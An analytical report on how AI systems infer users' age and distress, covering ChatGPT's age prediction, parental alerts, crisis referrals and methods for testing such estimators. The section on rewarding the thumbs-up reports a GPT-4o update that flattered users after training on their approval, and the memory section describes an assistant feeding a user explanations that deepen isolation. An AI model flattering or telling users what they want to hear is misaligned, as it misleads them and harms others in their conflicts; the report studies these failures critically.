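OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. Users who give an age under 18 when they sign up get teen protections automatically, so the prediction matters mainly for those who registered as adults. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as account age, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a user talks about. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* groups the method with YouTube's model.

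These signals are only indirect evidence of a user's age. A teacher who prepares homework in the evening may look like a pupil, and a 16-year-old who asks about tax for her summer job may look like an adult.

OpenAI moves an account into ChatGPT for Teens, which launched in August 2026, when it judges the user to be under 18. The chatbot is the same, but its settings, instructions and filters are different. It limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. It shows no ads, and the user can't switch off the content filter.

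An adult mistakenly classified as a minor gets an email and a prompt to verify her age through an outside company, Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI either a date of birth or its own age prediction. Once Persona has verified a user, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

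The appeal therefore relies partly on a second estimate, made from the user's face. In the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI says ChatGPT is safer for teens* (2026), a researcher at the policy institute RAND describes how users fooled the face scan on the gaming platform Roblox. Some used avatars or a photo of Kurt Cobain, and one boy who drew wrinkles and stubble on his face in marker was classed as over 21. Roblox is also a Persona customer, according to Biometric Update, though its check may differ from ChatGPT's. A minor who fooled ChatGPT's check would apparently be exempt from age prediction from then on, so the error would be harder to correct than the original one.

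### Two errors and one threshold

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at one point classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. OpenAI told the newspaper that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* applies the rate to an estimated 100 million underage users a week, which would mean about 12 million misclassified minors. That figure assumes the rate holds for all underage users, including teenagers who gave their true age and needed no prediction. The rate among minors who registered as adults could be very different.

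When a classifier labels a minor as an adult, the harm depends on what the adult version allows. OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic text chats, and its own advisory council unanimously opposed it, partly because minors would find ways in. In early March the company postponed the feature indefinitely, which reduced the potential harm from each error but did not make the classifier more accurate.

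Chatbots also mistake adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult subscribers who found themselves in the teen version, some of whom said they would rather cancel than upload a selfie. Such complaints can't be used to calculate an error rate. They also overrepresent misclassified adults, because an adult who loses features will notice and object, while a 14-year-old who gets the adult version has no reason to report it. A company that tuned its system to reduce complaints would therefore miss more minors.

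Suppose the model gives each account a score, with higher scores for accounts that look younger, and OpenAI restricts every account above a threshold. The scores of adults and minors overlap. If each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, the errors depend on how far apart the two averages are. These figures are invented to show the trade-off:

| Minors classed as adults | Adults classed as minors, averages 2 standard deviations apart | Adults classed as minors, averages 3 standard deviations apart |
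|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9% | 1% |
| 12% | 20% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 36% | 9% |
| 2% | 52% | 17% |

Changing the threshold moves the system up or down a column, which reduces one error but increases the other. Moving to the right-hand column reduces both errors but requires better signals. Because adults far outnumber minors, even a small percentage of adults is a large number of people. With 100 million minors and 900 million adults, lowering the share of minors missed from 12 to 5 percent in the right-hand column would protect 7 million more minors and restrict about 48 million more adults.

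The company can also make errors less harmful, even if they remain as frequent. A quick, private appeal helps adults who are mistaken for minors. Milder restrictions for uncertain accounts would help both adults and minors, since fewer people would get entirely the wrong treatment. OpenAI says it defaults to a safer experience when it isn't confident about someone's age.

OpenAI has published little that would let outsiders judge how well its age prediction works. It concedes on its help page that the prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. The RAND researcher points out that OpenAI's launch materials for ChatGPT for Teens left out the share of teenagers that the system identifies. That share alone wouldn't be enough, because a system could identify every teenager by treating all users as teenagers. OpenAI would also have to publish how often the system mistakes adults for teenagers,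 with both rates measured at the threshold it uses and preferably for users who had misstated their age.

### Thirteen in the chat, adult in the settings

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT's age prediction in 2026. Its testers registered accounts as adults and, over a week, sent 982 prompts that pointed to a younger user, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users*. They mentioned puberty, middle school and needing a parent's permission, and eventually wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but no account moved to the teen version.

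OpenAI responded that the system deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to make a prediction (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). In the meantime, users get some added protections, though weaker ones than in the teen version. A one-week test therefore can't show that the accounts would never have switched to the teen version. The testers' accounts may also have looked adult in other ways, such as the hours they were active.

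Still, two weeks is a long time for a child to wait after stating her age. Another problem is that the language model that writes the replies received her stated age, but the separate system that sets the account's age category did not act on it. Repeated first-person statements are much stronger evidence of age than the time of day, though there are reasons not to switch an account on one remark, since people write fiction and parents ask questions in a child's voice. OpenAI could provisionally apply the full teen protections after repeated statements and let the slower age prediction confirm or lift them. An adult restricted by mistake would temporarily lose some features or have to verify her age.

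### Who learns about a crisis

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would route some sensitive ChatGPT conversations, including those with signs of acute distress, to its slower reasoning models, which it had found to follow safety guidelines more consistently. ChatGPT may also respond to signs of distress by giving the number of a crisis line or urging the user to see a doctor.

OpenAI can alert a parent about a teenager's conversation, but only if the two have linked their accounts. Its software flags content that suggests suicide, self-harm, violence or, since August 2026, eating disorders. OpenAI's head of youth and families said in Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that full-time employees review everything the software flags before a parent is notified. The company aims to notify the parent within an hour of the prompt, by email, text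 message or push notification.

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes emotion classifiers that inform a human decision from those that trigger an automatic response. ChatGPT's alerts are the first kind, and its age switch is the second. Human review makes sense when the state being detected is rare, because most flags would be false alarms even with a good classifier. But reviewers see only the conversations the software flags, so they can't help a teenager whose conversation it missed.

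OpenAI's published error rates mostly concern its models' replies. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader judged 77 percent of the model's replies acceptable before an update and 91 percent after it. OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose, so the remaining 9 percent is not an estimate of failures in ordinary use. It also doesn't measure the share of distressed users whom the detector misses, which a parent relying on alerts would need to know.

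Common Sense Media (2025) found that leading chatbots often gave appropriate replies to clear mental-health prompts in brief exchanges, but missed warning signs and became distracted in longer ones. Scores from single-message tests may therefore poorly predict how a chatbot performs in an hour-long conversation.

### An hour without an alert

Common Sense Media tested the alerts and reported the results in its full assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers created more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent's account. They played four invented teenagers, two with an eating disorder, one who was suicidal and one who was harming herself. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges. No parent account received an alert.

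Alerts did arrive on two accounts that the testers were using for a much larger set of mental-health prompts:

| Accounts | Prompts | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts, after the August launch | 607 | None |
| One account before the launch | 990, of which 541 warranted a crisis resource | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
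| One account after the launch | 450, of which 251 warranted a crisis resource | Two, each within an hour of testing on the topic |

The alerts on the newer account didn't give the time of the conversation, and they weren't repeated when the testers kept discussing the same subjects. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework would get little protection the first time she disclosed a crisis.

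OpenAI disputes the result. It said in a statement to Marketplace (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026) that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. It told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and then added this to a help article. It also told Engadget that a technical issue may have delayed messages. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more. Fowler, who works at the institute that ran the tests, says in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that the failures continued well beyond the three-hour window.

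The linking delay probably explains some but not all of the missing alerts. The assessment doesn't include the number of accounts on each side of the three-hour line, which would help a good deal in judging how many.

The theory about account history has weaker support than the finding that no alerts came. It rests on four alerts from two accounts, which differed from the new ones in several other ways. They had received far more prompts, and so had more chances to set off an alert. They had presumably been linked for longer, and they were paid accounts, while the new ones were free. One alert came from a conversation on August 28, only three days after the second round of testing began, so unless testers had used that account earlier, it can't have had weeks of sensitive conversations in its history. A cleaner test would be to link identical accounts for several days, give half of them a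 history of homework and half a history of distress, and then send the same disclosure from all of them.

Under either explanation, a worried parent who links the accounts in the evening may get no warning that night. Common Sense Media says some AI mental-health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. A general chatbot has far more conversations to screen and a lower share of users in crisis, so it would be hard to match that speed without many more false alarms.

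An alert can also be the wrong action when the estimate is right. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and told ChatGPT that contacting him would put her in danger. The test counted the missing alert as a failure, as it did for the others. A reviewer who had read the conversation might reasonably have looked for someone else to contact, but the alert system offers only the linked parent.

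### Fewer hotline numbers

The same assessment compared ChatGPT's replies before and after the teen version launched. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance, independently of ChatGPT's replies, that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource. On matched prompts, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent. Referrals to a specific medical or mental-health professional fell from 68 to 58 percent, and urgent language from 88 to 78 percent. However, ChatGPT became more likely to tell teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. After the launch, more than one in four of the prompts that warranted a referral to some resource got no referral.

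OpenAI told Fried that its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the same period. Both claims can be true, because Common Sense Media sent the same prompts twice, while OpenAI counted displays across its real traffic. Displays could rise because more teenagers were in crisis, because OpenAI had identified more accounts as teenage, or because the hotline appeared more often when nobody needed it. OpenAI's figure measures how often the hotline appeared, and it would need to be compared with the number of users who should have seen it.

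The test has limits, most of which Common Sense Media acknowledges. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused the decline. The testers did not measure how often they agreed when scoring replies. They tested only from the San Francisco Bay Area and left out voice conversations. The institute receives money from the industry, including the OpenAI Foundation, and says it keeps full editorial control.

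A missing hotline number also doesn't establish that ChatGPT misread the user. In one reply, which Common Sense Media praised, it recognised physical danger signs in a girl with an eating disorder and told her to tell her mother and see a pediatrician. A count of hotline numbers would record that reply as a lapse, so the count doesn't separate replies that missed a crisis from replies that recognised one and responded in another way. The fall in professional referrals is harder to explain this way.

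### Rewarding the thumbs-up

Developers also want to know whether an answer helped. ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, and OpenAI can use these ratings in training. The ratings are easy to collect in large numbers, but they reflect what users think of a reply when they read it. A user who asks whether to confront her sister can rate the advice immediately, though she won't find out whether it was good until after she talks to her sister. By then, she is unlikely to go back and change the rating.

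On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In an account published that May, OpenAI explained that it trains a model on a combination of reward signals, each scoring replies by a different standard. The update had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

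Before release, the new model did well on standard evaluations, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the good evaluation and trial results. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured flattery.

The user trial was unlikely to catch this fault, because new users also approve of flattering responses. The expert testers, who judged the model's behavior by something other than user approval, did notice it. Their evidence was vague and came from a few people, so it was easy to overrule.

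OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its launch process and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let some users try updates early and give feedback. These early trials seem less useful than the other two changes because they again rely on users' approval.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the experiments with simulated approval described earlier produced a similar fault under controlled conditions. But the company changed several things in one update and has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the clicks, so it is unknown how much of the flattery they caused.

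Later events showed how hard it is to interpret users' satisfaction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, some users were distraught, and 404 Media quotes one who wrote of talking to nobody else. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that precautions about mental health had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. He promised a version that "behaves more like what people liked about 4o" (Fortune, 2025). People may have liked its warmth, its flattery or both, and their ratings don't show which. A warm reply might comfort one user and deepen another's isolation, so no single setting will suit everyone.

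There is some evidence that users can approve of conversations that don't benefit them. Ifländer and colleagues cite studies in which people who talked with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to resolve a conflict with someone else. The user might well give such a conversation a thumbs-up, but the other person in the conflict can't rate it. They also cite an analysis of chat logs in which more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were flattering or too agreeable. Those logs came from people who had already been harmed, so the figure doesn't show how common the behavior is among users in general.

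### Wrong guesses that last

A chatbot with memory can carry a mistake about a user into later conversations, whereas one without memory starts each conversation afresh. Suppose a woman asks for advice about a friend with an eating disorder, and the system stores a note that she has the disorder herself. When she later asks for a lighter version of a recipe, the note goes into the model's input along with her question, and the chatbot answers with a warning about restricting food. If she is annoyed and stops asking about food, the system gets no new evidence to correct the note.

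*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) makes the general argument that memory can carry a mistaken assumption from one day to the next, just as it can carry a useful preference. In its hypothetical example, a user repeatedly asks whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is kind and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would find nothing wrong. But over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps supplying them.

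Li and colleagues present this as a risk to investigate. They do not measure how often it happens, and they explain why that would be difficult. If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have led them to use it, or both. An average across users could also hide harm to a few of them.

There is little direct evidence about the effects of memory. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that memory had made flattery worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Common Sense Media ran its tests with memory on, the default setting, but did not compare accounts with and without it. It suggested that alerts depend on past conversations, which, if true, would mean that a user's history changes how the system treats a new message.

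Age prediction is the clearest working example of a lasting profile. It assigns the account a category that changes every later conversation until the prediction changes or the user verifies her age. A wrong category might be self-reinforcing, because an adult in the teen version can no longer discuss some adult subjects, so the topics in her account may come to look more like a teenager's. Nobody outside OpenAI has tested whether this happens, and the company could prevent it by basing its predictions only on what users do when the restrictions are off.

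A user can at least see the age category in her settings and challenge it with evidence, which is harder with a note buried in a chatbot's memory. The woman with the recipe would first have to work out that a wrong note caused the warning, and she might instead conclude that the chatbot is preachy about food.

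## Testing before release and monitoring in use

Developers can look for misreadings before release, when they control the conditions, and during use, when they usually can't observe the user's true state. Every check misses some faults. For example, an accuracy test on recorded data won't show that a system overreacts once its actions start to affect the user. The table lists each failure with a check that would reveal it and one that would miss it.

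| Failure | A check that would reveal it | A check that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator works badly for some people | Testing on new people, with separate results for each group | Average accuracy on familiar people |
| A few errors do most of the harm | Weighting each error by the harm of the resulting action | Overall accuracy |
| The system overreacts to its own effects | Running the whole loop on a simulated patient | Accuracy on recorded data |
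| Unusual inputs produce a dangerous output | An automated search for such inputs | Average error on ordinary inputs |
| A sensor freezes at a plausible value | Comparing each reading with a prediction | Checking that readings fall in the normal range |
| A sensor is always wrong by the same amount | An independent measurement | Comparing each reading with a prediction |
| The system misses people who need help | Examining a random sample of people it didn't flag | Reviewing only the people it flagged |
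| A signal comes to mean something different | Repeating a task in which the user's intention is known | Comparing the overall mix of signals, if the mix stays the same |
| An action improves the proxy but not the user's state | Withholding the action at random and measuring the outcome separately | Comparing the proxy before and after |

### New people and overlooked groups

The developer of a stress estimator should test it on people whose data she didn't use in training. A common method is to train the model on all but one participant, test it on the one left out, and repeat for each participant. If she splits the recordings at random instead, the same people will appear in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by recognising them. EEG models retain enough information to identify people. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) identified the person 48.1 percent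 of the time from the internal representations of models trained for another purpose, against 6.7 percent by chance.

In the workload studies, average accuracy was about five points lower on new people. An average can still hide a minority whom the system misreads every time, so the developer also needs a result for each person, and the number of people tested matters more than the number of readings. If the estimator fails for 14 percent of users, a random sample of 20 has about a one in twenty chance of including none of them. So even if the estimator works well for all 20 people in a test, the developer can't confidently rule out a failure rate of 14 percent. If it worked well for all 60 people in a larger test, the highest failure rate that couldn't be ruled out would fall to about 5 percent.

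Testing each group separately exposed the racial bias in the software that predicted health costs. Developers often can't make such a comparison, because they don't record users' ethnicity or health, or may not lawfully use that data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, extends the permission to process sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias to AI systems outside the high-risk category, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. This permission won't help with groups that nobody thought to compare. A company would find the problem with terse writers only if it suspected that writing style mattered, or if it looked at the individual users with the worst results and asked what they had in common.

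### Errors weighted by harm

Accuracy treats every error as equally bad. To choose between two distress detectors, a developer should also consider what the system does with each classification. Suppose she tests both on 10,000 conversations, 200 of them with distressed users:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| Distressed users missed | 20 | 60 |
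| False alarms | 490 | 98 |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Detector B is more accurate, but it misses three times as many distressed users. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, A's 20 misses and 490 false alarms add up to 890 units of harm, and B's 60 misses and 98 false alarms add up to 1,298. If a miss is only five times as harmful, the totals are 590 and 398, so B does less harm. The two detectors do equal harm when a miss is 9.8 times as harmful as a false alarm.

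The ratio depends on the action. If the system only adds a helpline number to its reply, a false alarm does the user very little harm, and A is probably the better choice. If it phones her parents, a false alarm could damage her trust in them or in the service, and B might be better. A developer who changes the policy therefore has to repeat the comparison, even if the detector stays the same.

Nobody can measure these ratios precisely, but the developer can report the results over a range of plausible values and ask clinicians and users how harmful they think each error would be. Physical measurements sometimes help. In the experiments with powered legs, the change in mechanical work and the phase of the stride distinguished harmless errors from those that threatened the wearer's balance.

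### The whole loop and its sensors

A patient simulator is a mathematical model of a body that responds to the system's actions. At each step, the simulator produces a sensor reading, the system chooses an action, and the simulated body changes before the next reading. Recorded data can't show how a person would have responded to the system's actions, because the recorded person was responding to whatever happened that day. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes from the Universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal tests of insulin-dosing algorithms.

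The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) includes entirely virtual tests and *hardware-in-the-loop* tests, in which real equipment runs against a simulated patient. Hardware-in-the-loop tests can also reveal equipment faults, such as a delay between the command and the dose. In both kinds of test, a developer can make the simulated patient twice as sensitive to treatment as expected and see whether the controller overshoots. Simulation can also show delayed effects, as when the simulation of 43 glucose meters linked small, steady sensor errors to changes in average glucose a month later.

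Simulators can test only the conditions their designers include. If a simulator doesn't include pressure on the sensor during sleep, it won't show how a pump responds when the wearer lies on the sensor.

Developers can deliberately add such faults to a simulation. Suppose an insulin controller corrects half of the gap between the reading and a target of 110 mg/dL at each step, and the sensor freezes at 180. Each step lowers the true level by 35, so it reaches the target after two steps and 40, a dangerous low, after four. A check that rejects impossible readings would miss the fault, because 180 is a plausible reading for a person with diabetes. A developer can repeat the test with readings that drift, arrive late or disappear, and record whether the system detected the fault and how far the simulated patient's glucose moved from the target before it did.

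Some faults are easier to create physically, as when testers tried anaesthesia monitors on paralysed volunteers and used a phone to test Ford's camera. In both cases, the testers had a specific idea of what might mislead the sensor.

### An automated search for dangerous outputs

A program can search for problem cases when nobody has a specific idea of what to test. Software engineers use *fuzzing*, which feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs to find one that makes it fail. Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025) applied this method in *Fuzzing the brain* to models for visual prostheses. These models convert a camera image into electrical pulses for electrodes in the eye or brain.

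They checked each output against physical limits. The pulses have two phases, so both must fit into the time before the next pulse begins. If each phase lasts $p$ milliseconds and the frequency is $f$ pulses per second, the pulse is possible only if

$$2p \le \frac{1000}{f}.$$

At 200 pulses per second, for example, each pulse has 5 milliseconds, so two 3-millisecond phases won't fit. For the retinal implant, the other limits were 0.628 microcoulombs of charge at each electrode, 6 milliamperes of total current and 100 active electrodes out of 225.

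The search starts with a few images. The program picks one, makes ten altered versions through changes such as rotating, blurring or brightening, and runs each through the model. It records any version that breaks a limit, but keeps a version for further alteration only if its output differs enough from earlier ones. To measure the difference, one of the two best methods divides the range of each safety measure into intervals and checks whether the new output falls into an interval that no earlier output reached. Without such a rule, the program can find one failure and produce thousands of near copies. In the study, a simple strategy without such a rule found the most violations, but they were among the least varied.

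The two best methods found more violations, and more varied ones, than random images did. They also did better than methods that try to activate as many of the model's internal units as possible. One retinal model produced more than 500,000 violations of the pulse-timing and charge limits. It had the lowest validation loss (average error on test images) of the six retinal models, though the losses may not be strictly comparable because its training data differed. Among the three brain-implant models, the one with the lowest loss also most often activated too many electrodes.

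Fixing one violation sometimes caused another. In a retinal model, penalties on both pulse duration and frequency led to fewer impossible pulses but more that exceeded the charge limit. A developer therefore has to rerun the whole search after each change.

All of this took place in simulation. The number of violations also depends on how long the program searches and how strange the altered images are, so it can't be used to predict how often a patient would receive an unsafe pulse. Implants usually have a further safeguard that clips or blocks such pulses. The bigger limitation for user-state estimation is that the test checks only whether an output is physically safe, so a stimulator that gave a safe dose at the wrong moment would pass.

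A mathematical guarantee can also hold while a model's decision changes. Some certificates prove that a small change in the input can't change a model's output by more than a fixed amount. Suppose the certificate allows the scores to change by up to 25, and the model chooses "left" over "right" by a margin of 2. Noise could reverse the decision without violating the certificate. Bindra found this problem in models that decode imagined movements from EEG. Noise designed to mislead the model cut one decoder's accuracy by 25.7 percent, while the certificate remained valid for all nine people tested. Natural noise rarely misleads a model this effectively, so the drop is a poor guide to everyday accuracy. The result does show that a certificate can rule out reversed decisions only if its bound is smaller than the margin between the scores.

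### Readings compared with predictions

Once a system is in use, it can check its sensor continuously with a *residual test*. It predicts each reading from the previous one and its own last action, then subtracts the prediction from the reading to get the residual. With the sensor frozen at 180, the controller predicts 145 after its first correction but reads 180 again, and the residual of 35 reveals the fault after one step.

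The test is much weaker against a constant bias. When the insulin pump's sensor began to read 40 too low, the reading fell from 110 to 70, a residual of −40. The controller then raised the glucose by 20 and predicted a reading of 90, which the sensor gave. The residual was zero from then on, because each prediction started from a reading with the same error. If the fault had been present from the first reading or had developed slowly, the residual might never have been large.

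A better model of the body helps a little. Suppose glucose tends to return to a resting level, and a share $a$ of any deviation from that level remains at the next reading. Let $x$ be the true deviation, $u$ the effect of the action and $b$ the sensor's bias. The next reading will be $ax + u + b$. The controller, which believes the deviation is $x+b$, predicts $a(x+b) + u$. Subtracting gives

$$\text{residual} = (1-a)\,b.$$

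If $a$ is 0.98, a bias of −40 produces a residual of only −0.8 mg/dL. If the residuals also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5, detecting the bias requires averaging about 350 of them, which takes 29 hours with a reading every five minutes. Even then, the average would not show whether the sensor or the wearer's body had changed. It would look the same if the sensor were accurate and her glucose had started to fall by an extra 0.8 mg/dL between readings, perhaps because she was more active.

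### Looking for missed cases

Detecting a constant bias in a glucose sensor requires an independent reference, such as a finger-prick test, whose errors have different causes from the sensor's. A second sensor from the same production line might share the first one's fault, so both would give the same wrong reading. A wearer who checks against the reference every morning limits the time a fault goes undetected to about a day.

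A clinical interview might be the best available reference for testing a distress estimator. Interviewing only the people the system flags would show how many alarms were false but reveal nothing about the distressed people it missed. To find them, the company would have to interview people the system judged to be well, who make up a very large group.

Take the estimator with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity in a service where 2 percent of users are distressed. Out of 10,000 users, it correctly judges 9,310 to be well and misses 20. About one in 466 of the people it judges to be well is therefore a missed case. The chance that $n$ random interviews include at least one is

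$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{466}\right)^{n},$$

which reaches 95 percent at about 1,400 interviews. At half an hour each, that is 700 hours of work to find, on average, three people.

Three cases prove that the system misses people, but they are too few to estimate its sensitivity accurately. The interviews can also be wrong. If they class 1 percent of well people as distressed, 1,400 interviews will produce about 14 false cases along with the three real ones, so the company would need a second, more careful assessment of everyone the first interview identified as distressed.

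Interviewing mainly people who scored just below the threshold could save effort. If half of the missed cases were among the highest-scoring tenth of unflagged users, interviewing about 280 people from that group would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missed case. But this would not find people whom the estimator wrongly gave very low scores, such as a terse writer who hides her distress. A sensible plan would sample more heavily near the threshold but also include some people with low scores.

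### Drift without labels

The relation between a signal and the user's state can change over weeks or months. This drift is a particular problem for people with paralysis who control a computer cursor through electrodes in the brain. When control gets worse, they usually have to repeat a calibration task, moving the cursor to known targets to retrain the decoder on their current signals. During ordinary use, only the user knows where the cursor should go, so the system cannot directly measure its errors.

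Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, developed a score called MINDFUL that tries to detect the decline from the signals alone. It compares the patterns of brain activity in the last 60 seconds with those from an early period of good control. The measure of difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, it is

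$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $x$ runs over the possible patterns. It is zero if every pattern is equally common in both periods, and it grows as they diverge.

The researchers tested the score on two people who had used fixed decoders, one for 142 days and the other for 28. Both were moving a cursor to known targets, so the researchers could measure the angle between the decoded direction and the correct one. For the first person, the typical error rose from about 27 degrees in the first three months to 88 degrees later, close to the 90 degrees expected from random movement. When the score used brain activity alone, its correlation with the error was 0.91 for the first person and 0.59 for the second. Including the decoder's output raised the correlations to 0.93 and 0.72.

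These are strong correlations for a measure that never uses the target. However, the recordings come from only 15 sessions with one person and six with the other. The first person had a long good period followed by a bad one, so other quantities that changed at about the same time would also have correlated with the error. A better test would set an alarm level in advance and measure how often it warned correctly for new people.

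The score could also miss some changes. Suppose a user moves left and right equally often, and the patterns for the two directions gradually swap. The decoder would then get every movement wrong, but the overall mix of patterns would be the same, so the divergence would be zero. Conversely, the score could rise without the decoder getting any worse. Both participants did the same kind of task throughout, but a person at home might switch from typing to browsing, which could change the mix of movements.

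Pun and colleagues suggest using the score to decide when to recalibrate, which seems a good use for it. A false alarm would only make the user do a short calibration task, and the task would show whether the decoder had really declined. A stress estimator could use a similar score, but a heatwave or a new exercise habit might trigger false alarms, and no calibration task for stress has equally clear targets.

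### Errors the user notices

People can often tell immediately that a machine has misunderstood them, and their brains respond within a fraction of a second. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews more than a decade of research on this response, called the *error-related potential*. When a brain-controlled cursor moves the wrong way, the EEG typically shows a positive peak after about 200 milliseconds, a larger negative peak at 250 and a larger positive one at 320. Classifiers can distinguish wrong movements from right ones from this signal with about 80 percent accuracy, and they still work several months later without retraining.

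A system can use the response to cancel a wrong command. In one experiment with two people, this reduced the error rate from about 30 percent to less than 9 percent. A detector with 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity would produce a similar reduction. If 30 of 100 commands are wrong, it cancels 24 of them, along with 14 of the 70 right commands. The system then carries out 62 commands, of which six, or about 10 percent, are wrong.

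The same detector would be a nuisance on a system that got only 20 of 1,000 commands wrong, because it would cancel 16 of those along with 196 right ones. The results in the review are mixed. Cancelling commands raised accuracy from about 70 to 80 percent in a study of 13 people, and another correction system increased writing speed by 40 percent, but an early study of two people found little or no benefit.

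Part of the response might come from eye movements or from surprise at a rare event. When researchers made 40 to 50 percent of the movements wrong, the response became smaller but didn't disappear, so rarity can't explain all of it. The response is also smaller when people only watch a device than when they control it. That is a drawback for monitoring automation, because a person supervising a machine that runs by itself may respond weakly to its errors.

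In *A Closed-loop Adaptive Brain-computer Interface Framework*, Chiang, Emmanouilidou and colleagues used the response to label new training examples while a person was using the interface. They report that adding a few trials produced a better model than training only on existing data. A detector that is wrong a fifth of the time would mislabel many of the new examples, so the labels need occasional checks against known intentions.

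An undo button or a "that's not what I meant" reply gives the system a clearer correction, and both are much easier to build. But users can correct only the errors they notice, and a person with high glucose may feel normal. The FDA also warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to believe information from automated technology without checking it. Some users benefit from the error, such as a 14-year-old with access to an adult account.

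The correction also has to reach the part of the system that made the mistake. In the week-long test of ChatGPT's age prediction, testers stated their age as 13, but this did not reach the part that predicts age. Even when corrections do get through, a fall in their number is hard to interpret, because the system may have improved or users may have given up.

### Withholding an action at random

The log of the excited trainee couldn't show whether the easier exercise had helped. The program could test this by making the usual adjustment with a probability of 90 percent each time it classes a trainee as stressed, and otherwise leaving the exercise unchanged. Since chance alone decides, the two sets of episodes should be alike in every other respect, and a difference in what follows would be an effect of the adjustment. Researchers who study health apps call this design a *micro-randomised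 trial*.

Suppose 80 percent of trainees recover within five minutes after an adjustment and 75 percent recover without one. From the log alone, the developer might conclude that the program succeeds 80 percent of the time, but it raises the recovery rate by only 5 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, she would need about 6,400 episodes if she withheld a tenth of the adjustments, or 2,200 if she withheld half. These figures assume that the episodes are independent. Repeated episodes from the same few trainees would provide less information.

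She must also measure an outcome other than the proxy, or the experiment will show only that the action changes the proxy. For a training program, the outcome might be how well trainees do on a later exercise without help.

Withholding interventions also yields data that the system's actions haven't altered. These data would help to expose self-confirming predictions like those in medicine. They would also help with retraining, because the new model could learn from episodes in which the system didn't intervene.

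An experiment that withholds an action at random may deny it to a user who needs it. No one should withhold insulin from a person whose glucose is dangerously high, or a crisis line from someone who is suicidal, to improve a dataset. In such cases, a company could randomise between two actions that experts consider equally acceptable. It could also restrict the experiment to borderline estimates, where it is uncertain whether acting is better than waiting. This second design would test whether the threshold for acting is in the right place, but not how well the action works for people in severe distress.

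### Abstention, small steps and fallback modes

A system can also reduce the harm from errors it hasn't detected. The simplest way is *abstention*, in which it declines to classify or act when the estimate is too uncertain. One measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a classifier gives class $k$ a probability of $p_k$, the entropy is

$$E = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

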